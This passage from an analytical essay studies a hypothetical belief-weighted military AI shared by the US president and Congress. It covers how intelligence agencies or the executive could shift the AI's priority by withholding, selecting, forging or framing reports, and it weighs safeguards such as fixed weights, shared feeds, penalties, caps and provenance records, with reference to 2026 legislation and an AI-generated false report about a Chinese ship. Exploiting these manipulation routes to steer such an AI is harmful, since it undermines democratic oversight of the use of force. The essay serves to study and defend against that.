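Elections come too slowly to prevent the drift. If reports arrive daily and 80 percent are hostile, as the executive predicted, the executive's weight passes 0.75 in about six days.

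Elections could still limit how long a president benefits, but a long lead is hard to reverse. Suppose the executive's forecast stays right for a four-year term. The foreign navy then becomes calmer, and only half the reports are hostile, as Congress had predicted from the start. Congress would need about three and a half years of daily reports to regain equal weight. For nearly all of that time, the AI would still give most of the priority to the executive, even though its forecast was now wrong.

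It is unclear who should hold this weight after a change of president. Under the theorem, the AI keeps acting on the goals and beliefs its principals had when they created it. A defeated president's goals would keep their weight, and the winner's goals could not replace them. Voters and the new president would probably not accept this.

Alternatively, the weight could belong to the office, and each president could supply new goals. A president could then inherit priority that a predecessor with opposite aims had earned. Suppose a cautious president forecasts that only 20 percent of reports will be hostile, while Congress forecasts 50 percent. The president is right, and after 20 typical reports has a weight of 0.98. If the next president valued interceptions as highly as the executive in the running example does, the AI would start stopping ships on that president's first day, even though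 the new president had never made a correct forecast.

Human organizations share this feature. The sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that an administrative apparatus is "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control over it." An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials. Otto von Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, then resigned as German chancellor and was surprised to see them carry on as before. But officials can resign or object when a new leader reverses their instructions, as some did over the war with Iran, whereas an AI that passed from one president to the next might do neither.

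A new president might also want to write a new prior, which could draw on four years of reports the AI had already received. If Congress could not revise its own prior at the same time, the executive would gain an advantage at every inauguration.

Congress changes too. Democrats are about to take control of both chambers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. If the Republican majorities of 2025 had written the legislature's goals into a shared AI, the new majorities would inherit goals they might reject. Changing those goals by statute would require Donald Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Changing the weights would be equally difficult. If the weights favored the president, he could veto the change, and if they favored Congress, either chamber could refuse to pass it.

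Congress would have more power over the money, because it normally votes on defense spending every year and either chamber can refuse. Funding for a shared AI would probably be a small item in a very large bill, which members might not want to block. If they did block it, command of the vessels would return to the president alone, and Congress would be left with the slow checks that the AI was meant to improve on, so even a Congress with a weight of only 0.1 might reasonably decide to keep paying.

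The president would find it much easier than Congress to back out of the arrangement. A president who had lost most of the weight could order a destroyer to stop the cargo ship, or declare that the statute interfered with the powers of the commander in chief. Critch and Russell note that contracts based on such bets work only if the principals remain willing to honor them after the bets settle. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing when the executive gains weight than when Congress does, because Congress could forecast better and still lose control of the ships.

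### When the president and the agencies disagree

The intelligence agencies answer to the president, but the president depends on them for information. A military AI with the president and Congress as its two principals would give the agencies no weight of their own. They could still gain control of it in two ways.

Agency analysts might write the executive's prior and explain the executive's goals to the AI. Any weight the executive gained would then advance the aims that the analysts had described. The agencies could also choose which branch gains weight by choosing what to report. If both priors assume a complete feed, forwarding only the five hostile reports out of ten raises the executive's weight to 0.91, as before. Under the same assumption, forwarding only the five quiet ones lowers it to 0.01. An agency that opposed the president's policy could remove nearly all the president's priority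 without filing a false report.

Weber thought officials gain power by knowing more than their superiors. A political leader, whether a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary monarch, is in the position of "a dilettante facing the expert." Officials then increase their advantage through secrecy. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but thought officials defended it far beyond those areas. They resist a parliament's attempts to investigate for itself because they want it to remain poorly informed and therefore powerless.

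Weber adds that an absolute monarch can be weaker against officials than a constitutional one, because the absolute monarch gets information only from them. Public criticism helps a constitutional ruler control these officials, and a ruler without support in parliament remains powerless against them. A president who kept Congress uninformed might therefore become more dependent on the agencies. If the agencies stopped sending reports about the foreign port, for instance, a congressional investigator might be the only person able to tell the president.

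But Weber did not think officials always win. Rulers can replace an inconvenient official because other people want the job. Being indispensable doesn't confer power by itself, since slaves were indispensable to economies that ran on their labor. Rulers also used councils in which experts checked one another, as experts can on the president's National Security Council today.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole turned Weber's argument into a model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. In the model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. The superior may overrule any recommendation, but choosing blindly could be disastrous, so an uninformed superior approves what an informed subordinate suggests. This gives the subordinate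 real authority without formal authority.

Suppose the White House can properly investigate 20 percent of decisions, and an intelligence agency knows the facts in 90 percent, regardless of which ones the White House investigates. The agency then has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of decisions. If the agency and the president prefer the same option three times out of four, the president gets the best available option in 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.75 = 74 percent of decisions. In another 18 percent, the president unknowingly approves the agency's preferred option instead of the one that is best for the president.

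Aghion and Tirole find that several conditions increase a subordinate's real authority, and a shared AI would create at least two of them: urgency and multiple superiors. A superior with an hour to decide has little time to check, and when there are several superiors, each gets only part of the benefit of checking. If the president and Congress each had half the weight, each would have less reason to investigate the agencies than a single superior would. Sharing the AI might therefore strengthen the agencies against both branches.

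But subordinates in the model work harder to gather information when they expect their recommendations to prevail. If the White House checked everything, the agencies might collect less useful intelligence.

A belief-weighted AI would also make real authority last longer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate loses influence over a decision once the superior learns the facts. With moving weights, earlier forecasts still affect the decision even if both branches now know exactly what is on the ship.

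The branches could instead make the agencies a third principal, since Critch and Russell's results apply to any number of principals. Suppose all three start with equal weights, and the president expects 80 percent of reports to be hostile, the agencies 60 percent and Congress 50 percent. If the agencies are right, 12 of 20 reports would typically be hostile, which would give the agencies a weight of 0.56, Congress 0.37 and the president 0.07. This version would make the agencies' power visible, but it would also let unelected officials pursue their own goals, which neither branch is likely to accept.

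### An estimate that constrained a president

A November 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran is the clearest example of the agencies limiting a president's options. The National Intelligence Council judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, writes that this seemed to undercut both the case for military action and the Bush administration's campaign for sanctions. George W. Bush complained in a memoir that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side," quoted in Common Dreams' *How an Iran War Was Averted* (2016). That opinion piece credits the estimate with preventing a war that Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney planned for 2008. Bush's complaint supports the weaker conclusion that the estimate made an attack harder to justify.

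Critics thought the agencies had overstepped their role. The Heritage Foundation's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* argued that the estimate in effect ruled out military action, and that weighing the costs and benefits of diplomacy is a matter of policy rather than intelligence. It also cited former ambassador John Bolton's complaint that several of the officials involved had come from the State Department and were not intelligence professionals. On this view, priority had moved from an elected president to officials with their own opinions about Iran.

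But according to Stanford FSI's *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Bush ordered the release of the estimate's key judgments, three pages of a 140-page analysis, against the agencies' wishes. Bush wrote that the conclusion was so surprising that it seemed certain to leak. The estimate therefore constrained the president partly because other people would hear about it, which fits Weber's view that public criticism affects who controls whom.

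If such an estimate went directly to a belief-weighted AI, it would take effect without a leak or a presidential order. If the executive had put the chance of an active weapons program at 80 percent and Congress had put it at 50 percent, the estimate would immediately cut the executive's weight to 0.29, and the agencies would not have to persuade anybody.

In 2026, by contrast, the intelligence director left the findings that contradicted the president out of spoken testimony. The same institutions can constrain one president and defer to another. The difference may depend on who leads them, how much their officials fear dismissal and whether anyone else will see what those officials wrote. An outsider who knew only that the agencies controlled the AI's intelligence feed could not predict whether they would shift its priority toward the president or toward Congress.

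### An intelligence director in charge of AI policy

One recent appointment brings control of intelligence closer to control of AI. In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy but does not command any weapons. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

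At its first official meeting, on October 15, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about hacks and other incidents. On December 3, members of the task force met AI companies to set dates for outside auditors and internal safety controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

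If a similar arrangement covered a shared military AI, Congress would depend on the executive for news of the AI's failures as well as news from the strait. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force has no durable strategy backed by congressional authorization, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The appointment could strengthen either the president or the agencies. Trump chose Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and securities regulator, and the task force answers to the White House, which suggests presidential control. But Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* relays a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced AI, and the new task force puts their director in a good position to give them one. Weber warned that a ruler who receives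 everything through one chief official comes largely under that official's influence. The fifth premise is therefore the least secure of the four that concern institutions. It is most plausible just after a president has installed loyal agency heads, and less plausible when the president is busy or at odds with career analysts.

### A parliament with a veto

Germany gives its legislature, the Bundestag, more formal authority over military operations. In 1994, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's approval for armed deployments, normally in advance. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the mission, area, maximum number of troops, duration and expected cost. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but can't amend it, and can later withdraw its approval. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must seek approval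 promptly and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses.

Accurate government forecasts do not weaken this veto. A chancellor who had correctly predicted every hostile report would still need a majority. Mandates also usually last about a year, so the government has to keep asking for renewals.

German courts can also decide what counts as an armed deployment. In 2003, German crews flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war, and the government did not ask the Bundestag to approve the flights. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that it should have, and that judges may fully review whether soldiers are taking part in an armed operation. A German government would therefore find it harder to win an argument like the Obama administration's about "hostilities" in Libya. But the ruling came five years after the flights, and such a delay would be far too long for an AI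 near a strait.

The veto has not made the Bundestag an independent judge of intelligence. The foreign intelligence service answers to the chancellor's office, and the Bundestag has approved nearly every request. Party loyalty probably explains these approvals more than secrecy does, because the majority that votes on the requests also keeps the chancellor in office. In 2001, Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops against terrorism with a vote of confidence, and won with two more votes than he needed. Germany therefore offers little evidence about what happens when two branches with opposed goals share a decision.

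Its rules on investigation are more relevant. A quarter of the Bundestag's members, or a quarter of its defense committee, can force an inquiry. The opposition can therefore pursue the kind of information Weber said officials try to keep from parliaments. In Congress the majority generally controls subpoenas, so the Democrats will gain that power in January only because they won the elections.

A German-style veto would not settle every decision about a shared AI. The Bundestag could authorize a mission in the strait and limit its length, but it could not vote on each ship within an hour. Inside those limits, the AI would still need a way to weigh the two branches' goals, and the same five premises would determine whether its priorities drifted:

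| Where priority goes | Conditions | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| The president | The AI weights by belief, the agencies report what helps the president, and Congress has not allowed for this in its prior. | The shortened spoken testimony on Iran in 2026 |
| The agencies | The AI weights by belief, the agencies write the executive's prior or choose reports to suit their own views, and the president cannot check them. | The 2007 Iran estimate, in part |
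| Congress | The AI weights by belief, Congress predicts the feed better, and the president keeps obeying the AI after losing priority. | The written testimony on Iran in 2026, if it had reached such an AI |
| Nowhere, because the weights stay the same | The law fixes the weights, or both branches make the same forecasts. | The fixed authority levels in Muses-Bench |
| Nowhere predictable | The AI cannot reliably keep track of its principals, so its priorities change from one conversation or software version to the next. | The models' errors in Muses-Bench |

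## Rules that could keep priority from following the intelligence

The executive can gain priority over a belief-weighted AI in four ways: by having better sources, withholding reports, choosing what the sensors measure, or deciding how to describe events. Congress and the president could write rules into the AI's founding statute to prevent this, but every rule has a drawback, and some depend on information that only the executive has.

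### Fixed weights

The simplest rule fixes each branch's weight at 0.5, so no forecast, hidden report or convenient definition can shift priority from one branch to the other.

Another case for this rule is philosophical and starts from doubts about the bets behind moving weights. Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) that people can agree on a plan for contradictory reasons. Suppose both branches want to announce an inspection zone near the strait. The executive wants more ships stopped and expects the zone to achieve that, while Congress wants fewer ships stopped and expects the zone to scare smugglers away. They agree on the zone only because their disagreements about the goal and the zone's effect cancel out. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity* and thought it gave a planner much less reason to go ahead than real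 agreement would.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a test that addresses this worry. A deal passes if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if all of them would also gain under some single set of probabilities, which nobody has to hold. The robot's bet on the color of the cake fails because no single probability of red makes it a good bet for both Alice and Bob.

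The deal over the naval patrol fails too, because there is no single forecast under which both sides would expect to benefit. Compared with fixed weights, the executive gains 4 and Congress loses 12 if all three reports are hostile. If one or none is hostile, the executive loses 6 and Congress gains 4. The executive therefore expects a net gain only if three hostile reports are more than one and a half times as likely as one or none, and Congress expects one only if one or none is more than three times as likely as three.

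An AI that adapts to evidence can still pass the test. If both branches would want to stop a ship that was carrying mines, a plan to board only ships with confirmed mines would benefit both under any forecast with some chance of mines.

One objection to fixed weights is that they make both branches worse off by their own estimates, as in the patrol deal. Both branches understand the bet and want it, so forbidding it seems paternalistic.

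That reply isn't convincing, because the branches would be betting powers they hold on behalf of the same public, not something of their own. Suppose a voter cares equally about both branches' goals and so adds the two branches' values together. Fixed weights always score 2. The patrol deal scores −6 after three hostile reports, 2 after two, and 0 after one or none. The deal therefore can't do better than fixed weights, whatever this voter believes about the foreign navy. A voter who strongly favored one branch's goals might still like the bet, but in the hope that their branch would win it.

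Even with fixed weights, the executive can influence the AI by shaping what the AI believes about the facts. For example, the executive could do this with the scanner that never misses a mine but flags many harmless ships, even if the weights were fixed and equal.

### Letting accuracy settle facts but not goals

Even if the weights on the branches' goals stay fixed at 0.5 each, the AI still has to decide whose forecasts to use when the branches disagree. It could combine them into one forecast, giving more influence to the branch with the better record.

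Gilboa and Schmeidler had already given this design some support in a paper with Dov Samet, *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). They required a planner to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They proved that the planner must then take a weighted average of people's beliefs and a separate weighted average of their utilities. The theorem leaves both sets of weights open, so the AI could weight beliefs by accuracy and keep the weights on utilities fixed.

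Suppose that stopping a ship with mines is worth +10 to the executive and +2 to Congress, and stopping a harmless ship is worth −1 to the executive and −11 to Congress. The executive alone would stop any ship with more than a 9 percent chance of carrying mines. Congress alone would stop a ship only if the chance were above about 85 percent. An AI that gave their goals equal weight would stop a ship if the chance were above 50 percent.

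Suppose the executive thinks a ship is 30 percent likely to carry mines, and Congress thinks it is 10 percent likely. After 20 typical naval reports, the executive's record has given it a share of 0.98. A belief-weighted AI applies that share to the executive's goals as well as its estimates, so it stops the ship. The alternative design accepts the executive's estimate of about 30 percent but lets the ship pass, because 30 percent is below the 50 percent required for boarding. Under this design, a good record gives the executive's estimates more weight without lowering the standard of proof.

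The executive could still get the ship boarded by claiming a 60 percent chance of mines. But that claim would be about a particular ship, and a boarding party could check it within hours. Under belief weighting, by contrast, a president can gain priority through forecasts about one subject and use it on another.

The drawback is much the same as with fixed weights, because the branches lose bets they would both have liked to make. The executive would also have less reason to share its best intelligence if accuracy no longer earned it priority, although it would still want the AI to have the facts right.

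### A feed that both branches see

If the branches keep weights that move, they could require every report to go to the executive, Congress and the AI at the same time. Combined with renewed forecasts, this rule would remove the advantage of a secret source like the clerk at the foreign navy's headquarters, since Congress could use the clerk's tips in its own forecasts.

Both branches might agree to this beforehand because each expects more evidence to bring the other closer to its own view, as Kartik and colleagues proved. Suppose the executive puts the chance of a blockade at 80 percent and Congress puts it at 20 percent. Both will see a report that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not a blockade is coming.

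| Accuracy of the shared report | Average estimate the executive expects Congress to reach | Average estimate Congress expects the executive to reach |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 36% | 64% |
| 95% | 64% | 36% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% |

Both branches also expect better evidence to shrink their disagreement, though they have opposite ideas about who will do the moving.

The proof uses the fact that a report multiplies both branches' odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the executive can calculate Congress's updated estimate from its own. Plotted against the executive's estimate, Congress's estimate forms a curve that bends upward if the executive started out more confident of a blockade than Congress did. A more accurate report spreads the executive's possible estimates further above and below 80 percent, and because the curve bends upward, the wider spread raises the average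 estimate the executive expects from Congress.

The theorem concerns averages, so a single report can still increase the disagreement between the branches. If one branch puts the chance of a blockade at 50 percent and the other at 5 percent, a report of a blockade from a source that is right four times in five widens the gap from 45 percentage points to about 63. With more than two possible outcomes, the theorem requires extra conditions on how the branches' beliefs relate to the evidence.

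It also requires both branches to agree on how the reports are produced. If Congress thinks the agencies filter the feed and the executive denies it, the two will interpret the same report differently and may still disagree after seeing more reports. A shared feed helps restore this agreement, but only if it contains everything the agencies collect. If Congress gets a copy of what the AI receives, any report the agencies withhold from the AI will be missing from Congress's copy too.

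Sharing does not stop the executive from pointing the satellite at the navy or choosing how to define "hostilities." It also exposes secrets to more people. After the 2025 leak about the Iran strikes, the administration said it would share less with Congress, and it would probably react the same way to a leak from a shared feed. Limiting access to a small group of cleared members and staff could reduce the risk of leaks, but that group would have to forecast for colleagues who could not see the evidence.

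### Penalties for missing reports

A penalty can discourage withholding even when Congress can't see what a missing report contains. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In their model, a larger penalty for concealment leads an informed party to disclose more.

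For a shared AI, the penalty could be a loss of weight. A quiet report multiplies the executive's odds by 0.4, so hiding one keeps those odds 2.5 times higher. If auditors caught every missing report, dividing the odds by 2.5 would cancel the benefit. If they caught only one in four, the penalty would have to divide the odds by 2.5⁴, or about 39, to cancel the benefit in the long run. An executive with equal weight would then fall from 0.50 to about 0.025 after auditors caught a single missing report.

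That would be a terrible result if the report was missing because of a broken antenna. It would also punish an agency for protecting the sailor on the foreign patrol boat. And Congress would gain control over decisions about war because someone lost a document, even though a lost document has nothing to do with which branch has the better goals.

Penalizing officials directly may therefore work better. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill offers a precedent. It contains many reporting requirements and restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Travel restrictions are a mild punishment, but they fall on the people who owe the report and do not affect the AI's weights.

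Any penalty depends on Congress knowing that a report exists. Congress can know this when the report comes from a satellite with a published schedule, but rarely when it comes from an informant Congress has never heard of.

### Intelligence of Congress's own

Congress could buy commercial satellite images, hire analysts or use AI forecasters that work from public information. It wouldn't need to match the intelligence agencies. Suppose the agencies send the military AI only the five hostile reports out of ten, which raises the executive's weight to 0.91. If Congress's images recover just two of the five quiet reports, the weight falls to 0.63, and the AI lets the ships pass. Congress would be equally tempted to send only quiet reports, so any rule requiring complete reporting would have to cover Congress too.

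Independent collection works best alongside penalties for concealment. In the model Kartik and colleagues use, a second source leads the first to disclose more when concealment carries a penalty. If neither disclosure nor concealment carries a penalty, the second source adds its own information but does not change what the first discloses.

These results assume that the two sources make errors independently of each other. Congress should therefore be wary of buying images from the same satellites that supply the Pentagon.

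The White House has made it harder for Congress to learn what contractors know. The November 2026 order requires contractors to consult the White House about any congressional request concerning their "communications or work with the executive branch," according to *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and its right to bid for new ones, though agencies decide what enforcement is appropriate. The order covers tens of thousands of businesses, the Los Angeles Times reported. In the same week, the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

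Under this order, a satellite company could probably still sell its own pictures to Congress. But if Congress asked what pictures the company had supplied to the military, the White House would hear about it first. Executive privilege has limits, and Congress could go to court over a refusal, but such disputes can take years.

An intelligence bill in the House could also reduce the supply of public images. According to ExecutiveGov, it would restrict government contractors' release of sensitive imagery that could affect national security. It would also forbid intelligence staff and contractors to use secret information to trade on prediction markets. This sensible rule against profiteering would make market prices a little less useful to a Congress that relied on them for forecasts.

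### Scoring only what neither branch controls

The branches could let the AI observe everything while changing the weights only in response to events that neither branch can cause, label or measure for itself. For example, the president cannot decide how many cargo ships a foreign harbor master records, but can send a destroyer to provoke an attack or choose to call an attack "hostilities."

This would prevent framing and self-fulfilling forecasts, provided that an outside body judged the results. The agencies would also gain nothing by withholding information about the scored events, since they would not control the records.

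However, the choice of questions would then determine who gained priority, much as the choice of where to point the satellite did. It would be fairer to draw the questions at random from a long list that both branches had written.

The rule is also hard to apply to the subjects that matter most in a war. American patrols, sanctions and speeches affect what a foreign navy does, so naval reports would not qualify. The AI might instead award priority for good forecasts of harbor traffic and foreign elections. A branch could forecast those well and still be wrong about whether boarding a ship will start a war.

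### Caps and resets

A cap limits how much priority either branch can gain, whatever the reason. Suppose the AI never lets the executive's weight rise above 0.70 or fall below 0.45. In the patrol example, it would then never intercept a ship or withdraw the patrol. Fixed equal weights would produce the same decisions, so moving weights would add complexity with no benefit. A cap strict enough to prevent the outcome Congress fears can easily also remove what Congress wanted in return.

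A looser cap is more useful because it keeps a lead from lasting. Without a cap, Congress might need about three and a half years to overcome a lead that the executive had built over a four-year term. If the AI had capped the executive's weight at 0.90, Congress would need about ten days. The cap would barely change the AI's decisions while the executive was right, but would change them a lot once the executive was wrong.

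Resets return both branches to their starting weights on fixed dates. Since the executive's weight can pass 0.75 in six days, the AI would still intercept ships for most of each month if the weights were reset monthly. A reset at every inauguration would not prevent this, but it would stop a new president from inheriting priority earned by a predecessor with opposite goals.

Neither rule requires Congress to know anything about the intelligence, which is a considerable advantage. But both rules treat honest accuracy and manipulation alike, so a branch that had been right would lose its reward at the same time as one that had cheated.

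### Disclosure after a delay

Some secrets that are dangerous to share today are harmless in a year. The statute could therefore require the agencies to give Congress and the AI every report after a fixed delay.

The political scientist Michael Colaresi has studied a similar arrangement in democracies, most fully in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). He argues that leaders need secrecy to act effectively, but that citizens have good reason to withhold support if leaders can hide their failures forever. Legislative committees with access to secrets, freedom of information laws and protections for the press can reveal abuses later. Leaders who expect this have more reason to behave well, and citizens have more reason to trust them in the meantime. Colaresi found that democracies with stronger oversight tended to do better in international disputes. Those countries may differ in other ways, so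 the finding doesn't prove that oversight caused their success, but it is evidence against the assumption that oversight must weaken a country abroad.

Late reports can fully correct the weights, because the AI multiplies the likelihood ratios and their order does not affect the product. If a late report counts the same as any other under the priors, the five quiet reports would cut the executive's weight from 0.91 to 0.10 whenever they arrived.

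The delay before disclosure has to be short enough to deter the people it is meant to restrain. A president in the last year of office has little reason to fear a disclosure two years away. But a shorter delay puts more sources at risk, and some, such as an informant who keeps the same job for decades, may never be safe to reveal. The agencies would need exceptions for these sources, and officials could misuse those exceptions, as they can any claim to be protecting a source.

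### Tests that officials can falsify

The rules so far mostly assume that officials may hide the truth but do not forge reports. Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta dropped that assumption in *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022). In their model, someone who wants approval can secretly alter what a test measures, at a cost. The examiner can't rely on the result alone, but can choose a test that takes cheating into account.

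The best test sets its pass mark above the standard the examiner cares about. It also gives candidates below that standard some chance of approval, so they have less to gain by falsifying their results. Some candidates who deserve approval still falsify theirs to reach the higher pass mark. If the examiner has a way to detect falsification, it can do better by giving suspicious results less weight.

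The AI near the strait has a sharp cutoff, which encourages cheating. After two hostile reports, the executive's weight is 0.72 and every ship passes. One forged report raises it to 0.80, and the AI intercepts. Suppose the AI instead intercepted by lottery, with the chance rising steadily from zero at a weight of 0.70 to 100 percent at 0.90. The same forgery would raise the chance of an interception from 10 to 50 percent, so the executive would gain much less from it. But few commanders or legislators would accept a lottery over whether to board a ship.

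Better outside information is an easier remedy to defend. Kartik and colleagues also consider a sender who can falsify evidence with some effort. They find that the sender gains less from falsification when the receiver has a better independent source, because the sender expects that source to weaken the false impression. Both sides benefit, since the sender wastes less effort on deception. This result assumes that the sender's benefit rises steadily with the receiver's belief. It may not hold when the AI's belief is near a sharp cutoff for action, because a false impression then only has to last until the AI acts.

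### Records of where reports came from

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with AI. The report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

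The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account of the mistake, which one of CNN's sources said had "almost started a war." An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report, which went out across the military. Service members were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered how the analyst had made the report.

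According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or what the ship was actually carrying. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone meant to deceive, but a forged report would have followed the same path and looked just as official.

A *provenance record* would have shown every reader the original evidence behind the claim about the Chinese ship, each person or program that changed it, and the other reports that relied on it. Suppose two more agencies had repeated the claim. An AI that counted three separate hostile reports would have raised the executive's weight to 0.80 and intercepted. If the records showed that all three came from one chatbot session, the AI could have counted them once and stopped at 0.62. When officials found the error,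 it could have removed the report and returned to 0.50. Such records would also have helped in the Gulf of Tonkin case, where officials treated one faulty translation as two pieces of evidence.

Provenance records are less useful against deliberate manipulation. They make forgery harder, because a forger has to invent a convincing history as well as a report. They can also expose a change of wording, such as the removal of "we assess" from the public paper on Iraq. But a record attached to one report can't show that another was never sent. A full history of each report would also help a foreign spy identify the source, so the agencies would want to limit who could read that history.

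### What Congress is considering

Several of these bills contain weaker versions of the rules above, though none would create a shared AI. The most detailed on record-keeping is the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which Adam Schiff introduced on June 8. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or attack targets. Each system would have to record its target selection data, its decision logic and its operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. Systems would also have to show operators, in real time or close to it, how good their data were.

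The HALO Act has two relevant gaps. It requires data sources to be open to audit by cleared Defense Department staff, but not by Congress. And because it covers weapon systems, it probably would not apply to a chatbot that an analyst used to write an intelligence report, as in the Chinese ship incident. The whistleblower protections that MeriTalk describes, which include confidential and anonymous ways to report misuse of AI, might partly fill the first gap.

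The bill also conflicts with the idea of a belief-weighted AI, because it would require a designated commander to keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force." An AI that intercepted ships whenever the executive's weight passed 0.75 would break that rule. The AI could recommend an interception, but an officer in the president's chain of command would decide.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar but less detailed rules into its fiscal 2027 defense bill, which it finished on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang 2026) reports that the text mainly follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's rules would require records of the data and logic used to select targets, and would create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Chinese ship incident might belong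 there, depending on how the Pentagon defined a near miss. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that these systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. A summary by the House Armed Services Committee lists a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Liang writes that it asks the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues without prescribing the answers. The House passed its bill by 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

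These rules were not yet law in early December. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the Senate bill stalled over spending and the war with Iran, so staff began reconciling the two versions in September without a Senate vote. It forecast that a compromise would eventually pass, but the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee doubted that Trump would sign one. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that twelve senators were still asking congressional leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

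The fiscal 2026 defense act already requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, and to describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. This gives Congress a list of exceptions, which is easier to check than a promise to report everything important.

The House intelligence committee approved its own fiscal 2027 bill in July. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would forbid intelligence agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees, and would give the intelligence agencies' inspector general more power to investigate fraud and abuse. The ban on concealment is close to the rule a shared AI would need, but it covers financial information rather than intelligence reports. Congress has a strong constitutional claim to know how agencies spend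 what it appropriates, which may explain why it started with money. The bill would also create a chief AI officer to coordinate strategy across the agencies, which might further concentrate control over their AI.

In late October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, also requested a closed briefing by November 11 on how the White House keeps records of its AI use. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that they cited the Chinese ship incident and a claim that Trump had asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. They wanted to know how the White House retains the questions and answers, who can see them and what terms its contracts with AI companies contain.

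Raskin and Garcia argued that such exchanges are presidential records, which belong to the public by law. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI results that they rely on for decisions or official business, but lets the agencies decide which results those are. An official could treat a chatbot's advice about a war as a personal convenience and keep no record of it. Because their party was in the minority, the two Democrats could only ask for the briefing, but from January their party will be able to issue subpoenas.

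The records in these proposals would mostly help someone reconstruct a decision after it went wrong. None of the proposals would require the agencies to tell Congress how many reports they had collected, a number that would be needed to enforce penalties for missing reports.

The table shows whether each rule stops each route from moving priority weight. Under the first two rules, intelligence can still change what the AI believes about a particular ship.

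| Rule | Better sources | Withheld reports | Choice of sensors | Framing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Both branches give up gains they expect |
| Accuracy counts for facts, with fixed weights on goals | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | The same, and less reward for sharing good intelligence |
| Shared feed | Mostly closed with renewed forecasts | Closed only if it includes everything collected | Open | Open | More people who could leak secrets |
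| Penalties for missing reports | Open | Closed where Congress can count the reports | Open | Open | Punishes accidents and the protection of sources |
| Congress's own collection | Partly closed | Partly closed | Partly closed | Open | Money, and resistance from the White House |
| Scoring only outside events | Open | Mostly closed | Closed if the questions are random | Mostly closed | Rewards skill at subjects far from the decision |
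| Caps and resets | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Honest accuracy loses its reward too |
| Delayed disclosure | Open | Closed after the delay | Open | Partly closed | Later danger to sources |
| Gradual cutoffs | Open | Less tempting | Less tempting | Less tempting | A lottery decides some interceptions |
| Provenance records | Open | Mostly open | Open | Partly closed | May help spies identify sources |
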